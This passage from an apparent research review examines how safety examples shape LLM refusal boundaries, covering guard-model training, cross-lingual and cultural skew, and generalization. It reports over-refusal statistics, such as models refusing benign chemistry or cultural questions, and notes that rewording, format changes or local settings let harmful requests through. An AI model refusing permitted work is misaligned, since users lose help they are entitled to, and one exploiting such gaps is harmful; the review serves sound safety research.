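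Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) took a more systematic approach, starting with a "constitution", a written set of rules that lists permitted as well as forbidden content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes how to acquire restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines. The researchers had a model without safety training write requests and answers for each rule, then had these translated and reworded. They used the resulting text to train two guard models, one to check requests and the other to check answers as the main model writes them.

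They then removed the examples that came from the rules for what is permitted, but kept a fixed pool of other benign text. At the same limit on false positives, the guard models caught over 40% more of the harmful attempts when the permitted examples were included.

If a kind of harmless request is missing from the training data, a guard model can miss more harmful requests, because developers limit how many harmless requests it may block. The model gives each request a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 harmless test questions score above the threshold because they mention chemicals, and that the developers will tolerate only five false blocks. They have to raise the threshold until 15 more of these questions pass, and every harmful request that scores below the new threshold passes too.

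Sharma and colleagues also removed three kinds of permitted examples, one at a time: harmless chemistry requests, harmless requests on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as help planning a bank robbery. (A chemical-weapons classifier should let this last kind through and leave it to other safeguards.) Each removal made the guard models worse, and the most important kind differed between the two models, so examples close to the boundary weren't enough by themselves.

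Benign examples can also be too close to the boundary. Anthropic's early version included automatically generated attacks, balanced by about as many benign questions on the same dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Anthropic left this data out of the improved version because the supposedly benign examples were too similar to the forbidden categories, which made the labels noisy.

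The early version blocked about 44% of traffic on claude.ai. An improved version for the same subjects blocked about 1.74%. The researchers had greatly expanded the permitted rules, but they had also reset the thresholds and added training data, so the rules can't take all the credit. The version for chemical weapons alone had these false-positive rates:

| Requests | Blocked by the guard models |
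|---|---|
| Random claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without them |
| Users' chemistry questions | 3.4 percentage points more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test for specialists | 26.05% |

The refusal rate on expert chemistry was almost 70 times the average over all traffic. Adding examples alone may not fix this. At equal robustness, larger guard models generally blocked fewer chemistry questions, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the smaller ones lacked the knowledge to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. For subjects where a guard model has that knowledge, they suggest the simpler repair of finding the harmless topics it wrongly blocks, adding rules for them and retraining. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that first screens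 exchanges with a small classifier that needs little compute, and calls the system's refusal rate in its first week of real use acceptable.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware, applies the approach to a guard model with downloadable weights. It argues that the 9 to 14 categories of earlier open guard models are too coarse to reveal gaps. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one has a benign mirror that keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary but changes the intent. A separate set of ordinary harmless requests guards against false positives far from the boundary. Both the harmful and the benign examples are in 46 languages, so that the model doesn't learn to treat a language as a sign of harm.

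On seven public tests, the smaller of two HaloGuard models wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones on average, while the larger wrongly flagged 3.5% of safe prompts. The smaller model had a better average score than guard models over 30 times its size, but those models also differ in their base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs. Such a constitution also covers only the subjects its writers thought to include. A subject missing from the rules is missing from both the harmful and the benign examples, so the guard model has to treat requests about it like the most similar requests in its training data.

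### Choosing examples for coverage

A selection of prompts that looks varied to a person may include many that a model represents in similar ways. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 adversarial prompts from 32 papers and recorded the hidden state that Mistral 7B produced for each one. Prompts from different families of attack often had similar hidden states.

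Their selection method compresses each hidden state into a list of 25 numbers, z. It then builds a set S one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt i that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in S:

next prompt = the i that maximises min ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over all j in S.

The researchers trained Mistral 7B on a fixed set of benign examples and 50 to 100 adversarial prompts, which they chose either with this method or at random. The table shows how many of 2,000 adversarial requests from WildJailbreak the model then refused outright.

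| Adversarial training prompts | Chosen for coverage | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 |

Choosing examples for coverage always produced more refusals than choosing at random, both in this table and on a second test, but only by 5 to 37 per 2,000 requests. In this table, the gain was at most about the same as from adding ten random prompts, and on the second test it was always smaller than that. Li and colleagues got a larger benefit from choosing varied harmful requests. Both groups varied only the harmful examples. If the added examples have forms that no benign example shares, the WildJailbreak results suggest that false refusals will rise, and counting refused harmful requests doesn't measure that.

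Random selection can work well if the pool already covers both harmful and benign requests. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 80,426 examples covering WildJailbreak's four kinds of request, and found that 500 random examples could work about as well as the full set. Such a sample would contain, on average, about 77 plain harmful requests, 101 plain benign, 142 elaborate harmful and 181 elaborate benign, so none of the four kinds would be missing.

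A random sample is more likely to miss rarer kinds of request. The full set has 524 requests about self-harm, which Cao and colleagues paired with supportive answers instead of refusals. A random sample of 500 from that set would include about three of them.

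## Cultural and language skew in the examples

Safety examples can be skewed in their language, in the norms behind their labels, and in the people and places they mention. If nearly all the refused requests in the data are in English, a Swahili request resembles them less, so the model may answer it even if it is harmful. If the labellers apply one country's laws, the model learns to refuse requests that are lawful elsewhere. And if a country appears mostly in harmful requests, its name can become a cue for refusal, as single words such as "drug" did in *Refuse without Refusal*.

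### The same request in two languages

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) combined 50 unfinished sentences, such as "A … tends to", with descriptions of social groups to make 4,900 English prompts. They then machine-translated the prompts into Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the prompts in English and none in Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

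Of the 169 refusals, 104 were on prompts about race or ethnicity. The paper gives a "refusal rate" of 17.8% for "Black person", but this looks like a share of all refusals, because 30 out of 169 is 17.8%, while a rate based on 50 sentences would be a multiple of 2%. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English sentences about a Black person, or 60%.

Zhang and colleagues count all 169 refusals as false because the sentences are neutral. That is debatable, since asking a model to finish "A Black person tends to" invites a stereotype. GPT-5.2's completions about race contained stereotypes 39% of the time in English and 51% of the time in Swahili. Part of this gap may exist because a refusal contains no stereotype. GPT-5.2 therefore avoided false refusals in Swahili, but it may also have given some answers that it was right to refuse in English.

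Native speakers also found systematic errors in the Swahili prompts, including an invented word for "Sikh". A garbled description might not trigger a refusal, but such errors are unlikely to explain why every refusal disappeared.

Other tests show no general drop in false refusals outside English. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts from a standard English test, machine-translated them into seven African languages, and had native speakers correct the translations. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *PowerBench* that refusals of the harmless prompts did not differ clearly between English and the African languages.

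Martorell and colleagues compared refusals in eight languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Chinese. Most of their 768 requests ask for help with gaining power or taking it from someone, without specifying harmful or illegal means. Averaged over models, refusal rates differed between languages by at most five percentage points for any type of request. Individual models varied more. The odds ratio between the languages in which a model refused most and least often was 1.5 to 2 times what chance would produce. But the models hardly agreed on which languages these were, as the average correlation between two models' rankings was close to zero.

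GPT-5.2's behaviour in Swahili therefore seems specific to that model. If a shortage of non-English safety examples mainly caused such differences, most models would probably be lenient in the same languages. A shortage could still affect particular models, especially if developers fill it in different ways.

### Replies that are neither help nor refusal

A model may refuse fewer harmful prompts in another language without giving more harmful answers. On the harmful prompts in TukaBench, the average refusal rate fell from 78% in English to 63% in six African languages, but harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%. Replies that neither refused nor did what the user had asked rose from 6% to 20%. In many of these, the model had misunderstood the prompt. Some models did become less safe, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave harmful answers to 14% of the prompts in English and 33% in the African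 languages.

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in ten African languages, which they call incidental non-assistance. An AI grader scored the language quality of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at 74 out of 100 in English but 8 in the African languages. An incoherent reply to a harmful request does no harm, so a simple count of harmful answers would make the model look safe. If the request was harmless, an incoherent reply can also look like a false refusal. Martorell and colleagues used a judge that counts replies that fail to engage with a request as refusals, and they acknowledge that some refusals in low-resource languages may reflect limited ability.

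AI judges also miss real refusals. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test led by Singapore, in which government bodies from several countries examined Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and had people check an AI judge's labels. Refusals in Farsi often began with an explanation, or offered a lawful alternative without ever saying no. The judge detected a Farsi refusal only when it came at the start of the reply. The Farsi evaluator suggested that the models had picked up a cultural norm, because a blunt refusal can seem impolite.

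A judge that misses refusals late in a reply can report a language difference where none exists. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless requests in both English and Farsi, but half of the Farsi refusals come late in the reply. The judge will report a false refusal rate of 20% in English and 10% in Farsi. One of the two models in the government test had a real skew in the opposite direction. It was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English, and often refused harmless questions on the subject.

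The judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.9% in Farsi. For TukaBench, native speakers sorted replies into refusals, harmful answers and off-target replies. GPT-4.1 matched their majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% of the time in Amharic. Newer judges matched it only slightly more often, with average agreement across six languages of 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.5, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1.

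Training a detector on the relevant languages helps more. Azime and colleagues trained a small model to recognise refusals in African languages. It scored over 90 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed refusals and false alarms, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70.

Judges can also bring cultural skew into training data if developers use them to filter examples. In the government test, a prompt asked for a ballad about a gunslinger in the Wild West. The judge accepted an English story in which Caleb defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi story with the same plot whose main character had an Afghan name. Its stated reason was that the Farsi story implicitly endorsed illegal weapons. The stories differed in more than the name, so this is only an illustration.

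### Whose norms decide the label

Some requests are legal in one country but not in another. One prompt in the government test, about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, was meant to check whether models would help violate copyright. The Cantonese evaluator, who worked from Canada, pointed out that Eliot's copyright expired there in 2016, 50 years after the end of the year he died. In Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years, it has about nine years left. The correct label therefore depends on the user's location, which isn't in the prompt.

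Countries also differ on which subjects are too sensitive to discuss. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models with 1.53 million survey responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Of the 864 survey questions, 29 were on subjects that Western safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 were harmless, such as how important family is. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

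Some of these refusals are reasonable. The researchers asked each question in three ways: without mentioning a nationality, by telling the model to imagine being from a particular country, and by asking how an average person there would respond. A model may reasonably decline to give its own opinion of homosexuality, but the average opinion in Jordan is a factual question. On sensitive questions, models refused less often when asked about the average person.

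Zahraei and colleagues then tested whether a model that refuses still has the relevant knowledge. Survey answers are on a numerical scale, so they scored each answer ŷ against the country's average y:

score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (y_max − y_min).

When a model refused, the researchers took the probabilities it had given to the permitted answers at the first token of its reply, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used them to calculate an average answer. For example, if the rescaled probabilities for answers 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the model's average answer is 3.3. If the survey average is 3.5, the score is 1 − 0.2/3, or 0.93.

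On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models with safety training. The researchers call this an "alignment veto", in which training blocks an answer without erasing the knowledge behind it.

The difference is small, equivalent to less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The two averages also cover different questions. Models refused questions about homosexuality most often and readily gave inaccurate answers about gender equality, so the hidden answers may score better partly because opinion on the refused subjects is easier to predict. When the researchers used ratings by three AI judges to widen the sensitive group to 222 questions, the difference in average scores did not persist.

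Interventions give stronger evidence that the model retains the knowledge. By changing the strength of a refusal direction in the hidden states, the researchers could move the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. When they removed the direction, the model gave the answer its probabilities had implied. In another test, they took questions that the model answered for one country but refused for another, and copied hidden states from the answered version into the refused one. This changed the model's decision in 42 of 48 cases, but the test covered only eight questions in one model.

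OLMo-3 32B, whose developers publish versions from each training stage, refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give became no less accurate. These results show that later training moved the boundary, but they don't show which examples moved it or whether their labels reflected Western norms. Developing a model locally doesn't guarantee that it will refuse fewer sensitive questions. ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic, had the largest gap, refusing sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often than harmless ones.

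Asking in the local language made answers slightly less accurate. It reduced refusals when the model was playing a person from the country but raised them when it was describing the average person. When asked in Arabic, models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. If a model's refusal boundary depends on the language of a request, it may therefore be the same for very different countries.

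### Groups and countries named in a request

Models can protect some groups less than others by refusing harmful requests about them less often. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for a blog post arguing that a group doesn't deserve good healthcare. They filled in each template with 41 different groups and tested the resulting prompts on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among nationalities, the models consistently refused least often when the target was American, Canadian or French, and Mexicans were always among the three most protected. Among religions, the models refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often.

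Since only the group changed, differences in wording can't explain these results. The models seem to have learned to recognise abuse best where it is most widely discussed. That would fit the uneven coverage of groups that *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* suggests. But Khorramrouz and Levy did not examine the training data, and a developer might also have chosen to protect vulnerable groups more strongly.

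The same association can lead a model to deny a group ordinary help. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In some prompts they asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person, and in others they asked what should be done about the person's housing or work.

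| Llama 3.1 8B | American | North Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about feelings, refused | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| Questions about what to do, refused | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none of these prompts. The comparison can't separate the effect of nationality from that of politics, because North Korea is under heavy sanctions, and a model may have learned to be more likely to refuse requests that could involve breaking them. Adding other sanctioned countries, and poor countries that aren't under sanctions, would help distinguish the two effects.

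Common ways of measuring bias hide this kind of skew. Many audits discard refusals before scoring a model's answers. When Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back, most of the scoring tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones rated the refusals as harmless, which made the treatment of North Koreans look less biased. Refusals were also easy to miscount. Twenty of Llama's refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't", and a search for the straight one missed them all. Without those 20, the North Korean refusal rate on the second set of questions would have been 1.15 times the American rate instead of 1.76 times.

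Larger comparisons find smaller effects. Martorell and colleagues varied the nationalities of the user and the person affected across 24 models. In requests to take power away from someone, the odds of refusal were 17% lower when the target was American or from a US ally than when the target was Chinese or from a Chinese ally. Refusal rates for the two sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. The countries aligned with China are also poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions, so alignment may not be the cause. Models from American and Chinese developers had the same bias, so the developers' national loyalties are unlikely to explain it.

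Changing the setting of a request can also make a model miss the harm in it. For TukaBench, native speakers adapted 100 harmful English prompts to African settings. For example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about the tactics schools use to cheat in Uganda's national exams. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to each version when both were in English.

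| Model | Original prompts | African settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 11% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 20% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 21% |

For GPT-5.2, the setting mattered more than the language. Translating the original prompts into Swahili changed its rate of harmful answers only from 1% to 0%. However, the adaptations changed more than place names, so some adapted prompts may be closer to the refusal boundary than the originals. For example, a question about how schools cheat could come from a journalist or an inspector.

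### Training on local examples

AfriGuard is meant to supply the missing safe and unsafe examples. Grok 3 wrote scenarios for the countries where the ten languages are spoken, and local people checked whether they were plausible and culturally accurate. For each scenario, Grok then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts, and three native speakers from the country labelled every prompt. After machine translation and human correction, there were about 2,000 prompts per language. Because safe and unsafe prompts share a language and a setting, a model can't predict the label from either of those alone.

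When Llama Guard and WildGuard misclassified these prompts, they mostly missed harmful ones, while most other existing guard models more often flagged safe ones. Adding only harmful examples in African languages might therefore help Llama Guard and WildGuard but lead the models that already over-flag to flag even more safe prompts.

Azime and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on AfriGuard prompts with matching answers or refusals, then asked them to classify new prompts as safe or unsafe. Tiny Aya Earth's F1 score in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8. The other model, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, improved mainly on the English versions, where its score rose from 41.8 to 82.0. Both models also gave fewer incoherent replies and more proper refusals or redirections.

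These scores combine both kinds of error, so it's unclear from them how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms and how much from catching more harm. Classifying a prompt is also different from deciding whether to answer it, as earlier experiments with reasoning models showed. The comparison was between two formats for the training answers, so it didn't test whether local scenarios work better than the same number of translated foreign ones.

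Still, this is the most direct evidence here that the examples themselves matter, because the researchers changed the data and measured the result. The OLMo-3 results link refusals to stages of training but not to particular examples. The findings on GPT-5.2 in Swahili, on North Koreans and on protected groups come from observing finished models, so their causes could include the original training text, a system prompt or a deliberate policy. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model on the same requests and labels, changing only the language or the countries named.

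### One boundary or several

A developer can add, for example, Swahili requests about Kenyan institutions and label them by the same policy as English requests about American ones. This would address the skew in languages and places without settling whose norms should apply, and it has few obvious drawbacks beyond the cost.

Separate boundaries are harder to justify. The argument for them is that any single set of rules will refuse some people's lawful requests, and the people who write the rules tend to come from a few countries. Zahraei and colleagues argue that developers already make this choice implicitly, without consulting the communities affected. But following local norms can mean enforcing local censorship. In the Oversight Board's tests, models already refused more criticism of governments in countries with restrictive speech laws. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) found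 a similar pattern in two image generators in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*.

A local boundary also depends on knowing where the user is. Suppose that a share w of the people who send a request live where it is acceptable, that a false refusal costs 1, and that an answer given where it is not acceptable costs k. Always answering then costs (1 − w)k per request on average, and always refusing costs w. A local boundary that gets the user's location wrong with probability e costs

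e[w + (1 − w)k].

In the table, w is 70%. The last column shows how rare location errors must be for the local boundary to outperform both common boundaries.

| Cost of a wrong answer, k | Always answer | Always refuse | Local boundary is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 46% |
| 20 | 6 | 0.7 | 10% |
| 200 | 60 | 0.7 | 1.2% |

A question about an old poem's copyright probably belongs in the first row, where a rough guess at the user's country is good enough. For a request in the last row, the guess has to be right almost every time. The language of a request doesn't identify the user's country that reliably, since French alone is an official language in 27 countries, and a determined user can claim to live somewhere else.

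## Whether the boundary carries over to new kinds of request

Developers need the refusal boundary to hold for requests unlike those in training. Suppose the training data pairs the question "How do I break into a house?" with a refusal. A later request can then be new in at least four ways:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | The same question in different words |
| Format | A command to write a guide to breaking into a house |
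| Category of harm | A request for help harassing a colleague |
| Setting | The same question late in a long conversation, or as a task for a model that acts through tools |

Many experiments on new requests measure only unsafe compliance or only false refusals.

### Wording and format

*LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that a model can fail to refuse a harmful request when someone rewords it, even if rewording harmless tasks does little to reduce the model's usefulness.

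A change of format can have the same effect. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote harmful questions as commands, then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the questions, the commands, or half of each. A scoring model rated how harmful the replies were. The model trained only on questions obeyed harmful commands more often than the other two did. The models trained on commands alone and on the mixture both gave relatively safe replies, so the training data doesn't have to consist entirely of commands.

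The ordinary examples may explain this result. Alpaca consists largely of commands with helpful answers. If all the harmful examples are questions, the model never sees a command it should refuse. The training data in the WildJailbreak experiment also lacked one side of the contrast, but here the missing examples are harmful commands, and the resulting error is unsafe compliance.

Bianchi and colleagues also found that a model trained without safety data tended to disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but would still write an argument for such a claim when told to. Their comparison of request formats measured harmfulness but not false refusals. A developer who adds harmful commands to the training data to correct this behavior may therefore also need harmless commands on the same topics.

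### A category of harm left out of training

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals spread to a category that the training data leaves out. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Alpaca, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to 92% of test requests. They then trained it on 1,000 more examples, half of them ordinary and half pairing harmful requests with safe answers.

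In the broad version, the 500 harmful requests covered many categories. In one narrow version they were all about harassment, and in another they were all about illegal acts. Two AI judges checked 700 candidate harassment requests for chemical or biological content and found two cases. They also checked 700 candidate requests about illegal acts for misinformation and found none. Chemical or biological content and misinformation then served as held-out categories.

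The researchers made four variants of each version. For each variant, another model revised the answers to follow a different written "constitution", based on consequentialism, duty, virtue ethics or subordination to humans. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, averaged over the four variants.

| Test category | No safety training | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
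| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Illegal acts | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% (held out) | 9% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% (held out) |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |

Much of the reduction in harmful answers carried over to kinds of request not used in training. On chemical and biological requests, training on harassment alone achieved two-thirds of the reduction that broad training did, but left the rate of harmful answers about four times as high. On misinformation, training on illegal acts alone achieved 86% of the reduction from broad training, but left the rate about twice as high.

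On chemical and biological requests, training on illegal acts worked as well as broad training. The chemical and biological category was not held out for this version, and it overlaps with illegal acts. For example, in one request that Del Pinal and colleagues class as chemical or biological, the user asks where to buy party drugs. A category's name is therefore a poor guide to how much a request differs from the training data.

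The style of the answers also affected how well refusals carried over. After broad training, the virtue and consequentialist variants gave harmful answers to 4% and 5% of misinformation requests. After training on illegal acts alone, the rates were 13% and 24%, a difference that a test on familiar categories would not have shown.

Del Pinal and colleagues explain the transfer by proposing that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning selects one of them. A character who refuses to help with harassment would probably also refuse to help with weapons. In support, they asked the models whether they endorsed various ethical statements. The consequentialist variant trained only on harassment gave the utilitarian answer on 84% of the relevant statements, compared with 61% before safety training. The duty-based variant gave the deontological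 answer on 96%, up from 63%. No training example resembled these questions, but the training answers gave reasons in the spirit of each theory, so the models may only have learned to reason in that style.

The harmful requests in this experiment can't reveal false refusals, because a model that refused everything unusual would do well on them. López-Ávila and colleagues found that most of the apparent transfer from politics to other harms was over-refusal. In this experiment, half of the training examples were ordinary ones, which makes wholesale refusal less likely. But after broad training, the subordinate variant avoided a clear position on 73% of the statements about utilitarianism, up from 7%. Evading a question about ethics isn't the same as refusing a request, but it suggests that the model became more cautious in general.

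Evidence from inside models is consistent with the boundary carrying over partly to new kinds of request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal directions across categories, each computed from 32 harmful requests that the model refused and 32 benign ones that it answered. Different samples from the same category gave almost the same direction, with cosine similarities typically at least 0.95. Directions from different categories were less alike.

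Recognising harm seems to carry over more easily. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) trained probes on the hidden states for all but one category of XSTest prompts, then tested them on the category left out. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in most categories, but fell short in one. The two groups were easy to separate in all 14 harm categories of BeaverTails, where the benign prompts don't closely resemble the harmful ones. Probes measure only what the hidden states contain, so a model may represent a new kind of request as harmful and still answer it.

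### Training a model to reason from a policy

A written policy covers cases that no example does, so a model that reasons from the policy might handle new requests better. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which is based on this idea. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), developers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policies, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer. They then train a model to produce that reasoning and answer from the request alone, so it has to recall the right policy itself.

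*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tests a related method, in which AI agents deliberate over the policies to write the training examples. The share of safe replies rose from 76% to 96% on requests from the training domain, and from 31% to 86% on requests from outside it. Although the starting rates differed, training removed about four-fifths of the unsafe replies in both cases, so the improvement carried over almost in full.

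Testing whether the boundary carries over requires measuring false refusals as well as safe replies. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, the extra false refusals of the reasoning method R2D appeared in a test on 500 ordinary requests from Alpaca, not on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A boundary that has moved that far into everyday requests will also catch many new harmful ones, even if the model is no better at telling the two apart.

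Written-out reasoning can also be a "rubber stamp" for a response that the model would have given anyway, as *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) warns. The paper's method rewards the model for exploring harmful lines of thought in its reasoning but still giving a safe answer. The exploration is meant to settle whether an ambiguous request is really harmful, and the method reduced false refusals.

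Sometimes a model must judge a familiar request under a new policy, as when a company uses a guard model built for other rules to enforce its own. In the formal definition, x stays the same while the harmful set H changes. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) tests guard models on such custom policies. WildGuard, which doesn't take a policy as part of its input, did much worse under them. Reasoning seems to help most when the new rules differ substantially from familiar ones. Guard models that reason gained only a little on a test whose categories overlapped with familiar ones, but more on a test with different and sometimes conflicting policies.

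### Long conversations

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests of false refusals. XSB has 340 safe and 240 unsafe single requests in 12 types, including XSTest's look-alikes and new types such as role play and strong emotion. MS-XSB has 30 scenarios, each with 20 requests that are safe within the scenario but often unsafe outside it. In one scenario, a language student wants German translations of alarming sentences.

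When people graded the replies of four models, DeepSeek-R1 had fully or partly refused 3.9% of XSB's safe requests and Llama 3.3 had refused 5.4%. Qwen2-VL, a small model that also handles images, had refused about 27%. (The paper's text gives 57%, but its breakdown by type supports the lower figure.) Qwen2-VL refused safe role-play requests especially often, with full refusals for almost half of them. The models with the fewest false refusals also refused fewer of the unsafe requests, at 81% for DeepSeek-R1 and 84% for Llama 3.3, compared with 91% for Qwen2-VL.

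In MS-XSB, DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of the requests in the first five turns but 56% over all 20, so its rate for turns 6 to 20 was about 51%. Qwen2-VL's rate over the same two spans fell from just under 40% to 27%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that each reply drifts a little from what the scenario calls for, and that the drift accumulates because later replies build on earlier ones.

The fall in answers could reflect missing information more than a boundary that shifts during a conversation. The models saw the scenario only at the first turn. After that, they saw only the new request and up to four of their own latest replies, so by the sixth turn the first reply was gone too. If a request is safe only because of the scenario, refusing it without the scenario may be correct.

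MS-XSB also has no unsafe requests, so it can't detect a model that becomes too willing to help as a conversation goes on. Anthropic's reviewers saw that error in Fable 5.1, which sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Long conversations may therefore cause both unnecessary refusals and excessive willingness to help, and a test with only safe or only unsafe requests would miss one of these errors.

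### Acting instead of answering

A model that acts through tools may have to produce a command, a mouse click or a set of coordinates instead of a sentence. The gradient account gives a reason to expect fewer refusals in these cases. Training on chat examples makes openings such as "Sorry" more likely after a harmful request, but a model that is about to produce coordinates rarely starts with a sentence.

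*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that the refusal boundary does not fully carry over to new kinds of request. It tested models that can process images on 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair asked a question about an image, and the other asked the model to locate something in it. Models refused the requests to locate something substantially less often, in every area of harm. Locating an object is a single step, but robots and programs that operate a computer depend on it.

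The researchers then fine-tuned models on safety examples and on benign examples paired with the models' own answers. The models got better at refusing harmful requests in both tasks, including in a domain held out of training, while over-refusal stayed limited. The models' internal representations of harmful requests moved towards the refusal direction, most strongly for the locating task, while those of benign requests barely moved. So the boundary can extend to a new kind of output if the training covers it. However, the evidence is narrower than the total suggests, because about 95% of the harmful pairs concern social bias and the held-out domain has only 164 items.

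Locating an object also doesn't involve a chain of actions that may each look harmless but together do harm. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 are closer to that case. The model failed more often on malicious hacking requests to a coding agent than on harmful requests in the chat tests. But the two sets of requests also covered different subjects, so the agent's tools may not be the cause.

### Why the gains from contrast pairs may be local

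Researchers saw the same problem in classifiers before they trained chat models to refuse. Training on counterfactually augmented data, the revised texts of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, reduces a classifier's reliance on the misleading features that the revisions target. But it can leave other useful features unlearned, and it doesn't always improve accuracy on new data.

A simple model of refusal shows why. Suppose that each request has a list of features, such as an alarming verb, a human target or a stated bad motive. The model adds up a weight for each feature that is present and converts the total into a refusal probability with the logistic function. It then trains on a contrast pair, with refusal probability p₁ for the harmful request and p₀ for the benign one. If a feature is present in both requests, its weight changes by

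η(1 − p₁) − ηp₀ = η(1 − p₁ − p₀),

where η is the learning rate. If the feature is present only in the harmful request, its weight changes by η(1 − p₁).

Suppose the model starts by refusing both the question about killing a person and the one about killing a Python process with a probability of 0.9. The first update on this pair lowers the weight of "kill" by 0.8η, so the model relies on the word less, and raises the weight of a human target by 0.1η. The weight of "kill" keeps falling until the two probabilities add up to 1. After that, training on the pair only strengthens the difference between the requests.

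Contrast pairs teach a model the distinctions that their writers chose to vary. If neither question in a pair states a bad motive, training on that pair doesn't change how much weight the model gives to one. If both questions in many pairs stated the same motive, the model would learn to ignore it, even though it might determine the right answer to other requests. The model could therefore handle every pair correctly and still help someone who asks how to open a car and mentions that it belongs to a neighbour.

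Real models can build new features during training, so this is only a rough guide. But it fits López-Ávila and colleagues' finding that their political pairs greatly reduced false refusals of political questions but hardly changed results on XSTest. It also fits Xue and colleagues' view that false refusals come from a mismatch between the benign training data and the cues that trigger refusal.

Guard models can show the same pattern. *UniGuard* (2026) added examples built from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a model applies written safety policies. The guard model's score on the test portion rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two other tests barely improved. These examples weren't contrast pairs, so narrow gains like these may be common to added safety data in general.

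A local correction can still carry over to other data sets. Lu and colleagues used only XSTest look-alikes in their contrastive stage, yet it reduced false refusals on four other sets. All of these sets contain many harmless requests with alarming words. A correction can probably carry over to wherever the cue it corrects appears, and a word like "kill" appears in a much wider range of requests than the name of a political party.

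### When a test is really unseen

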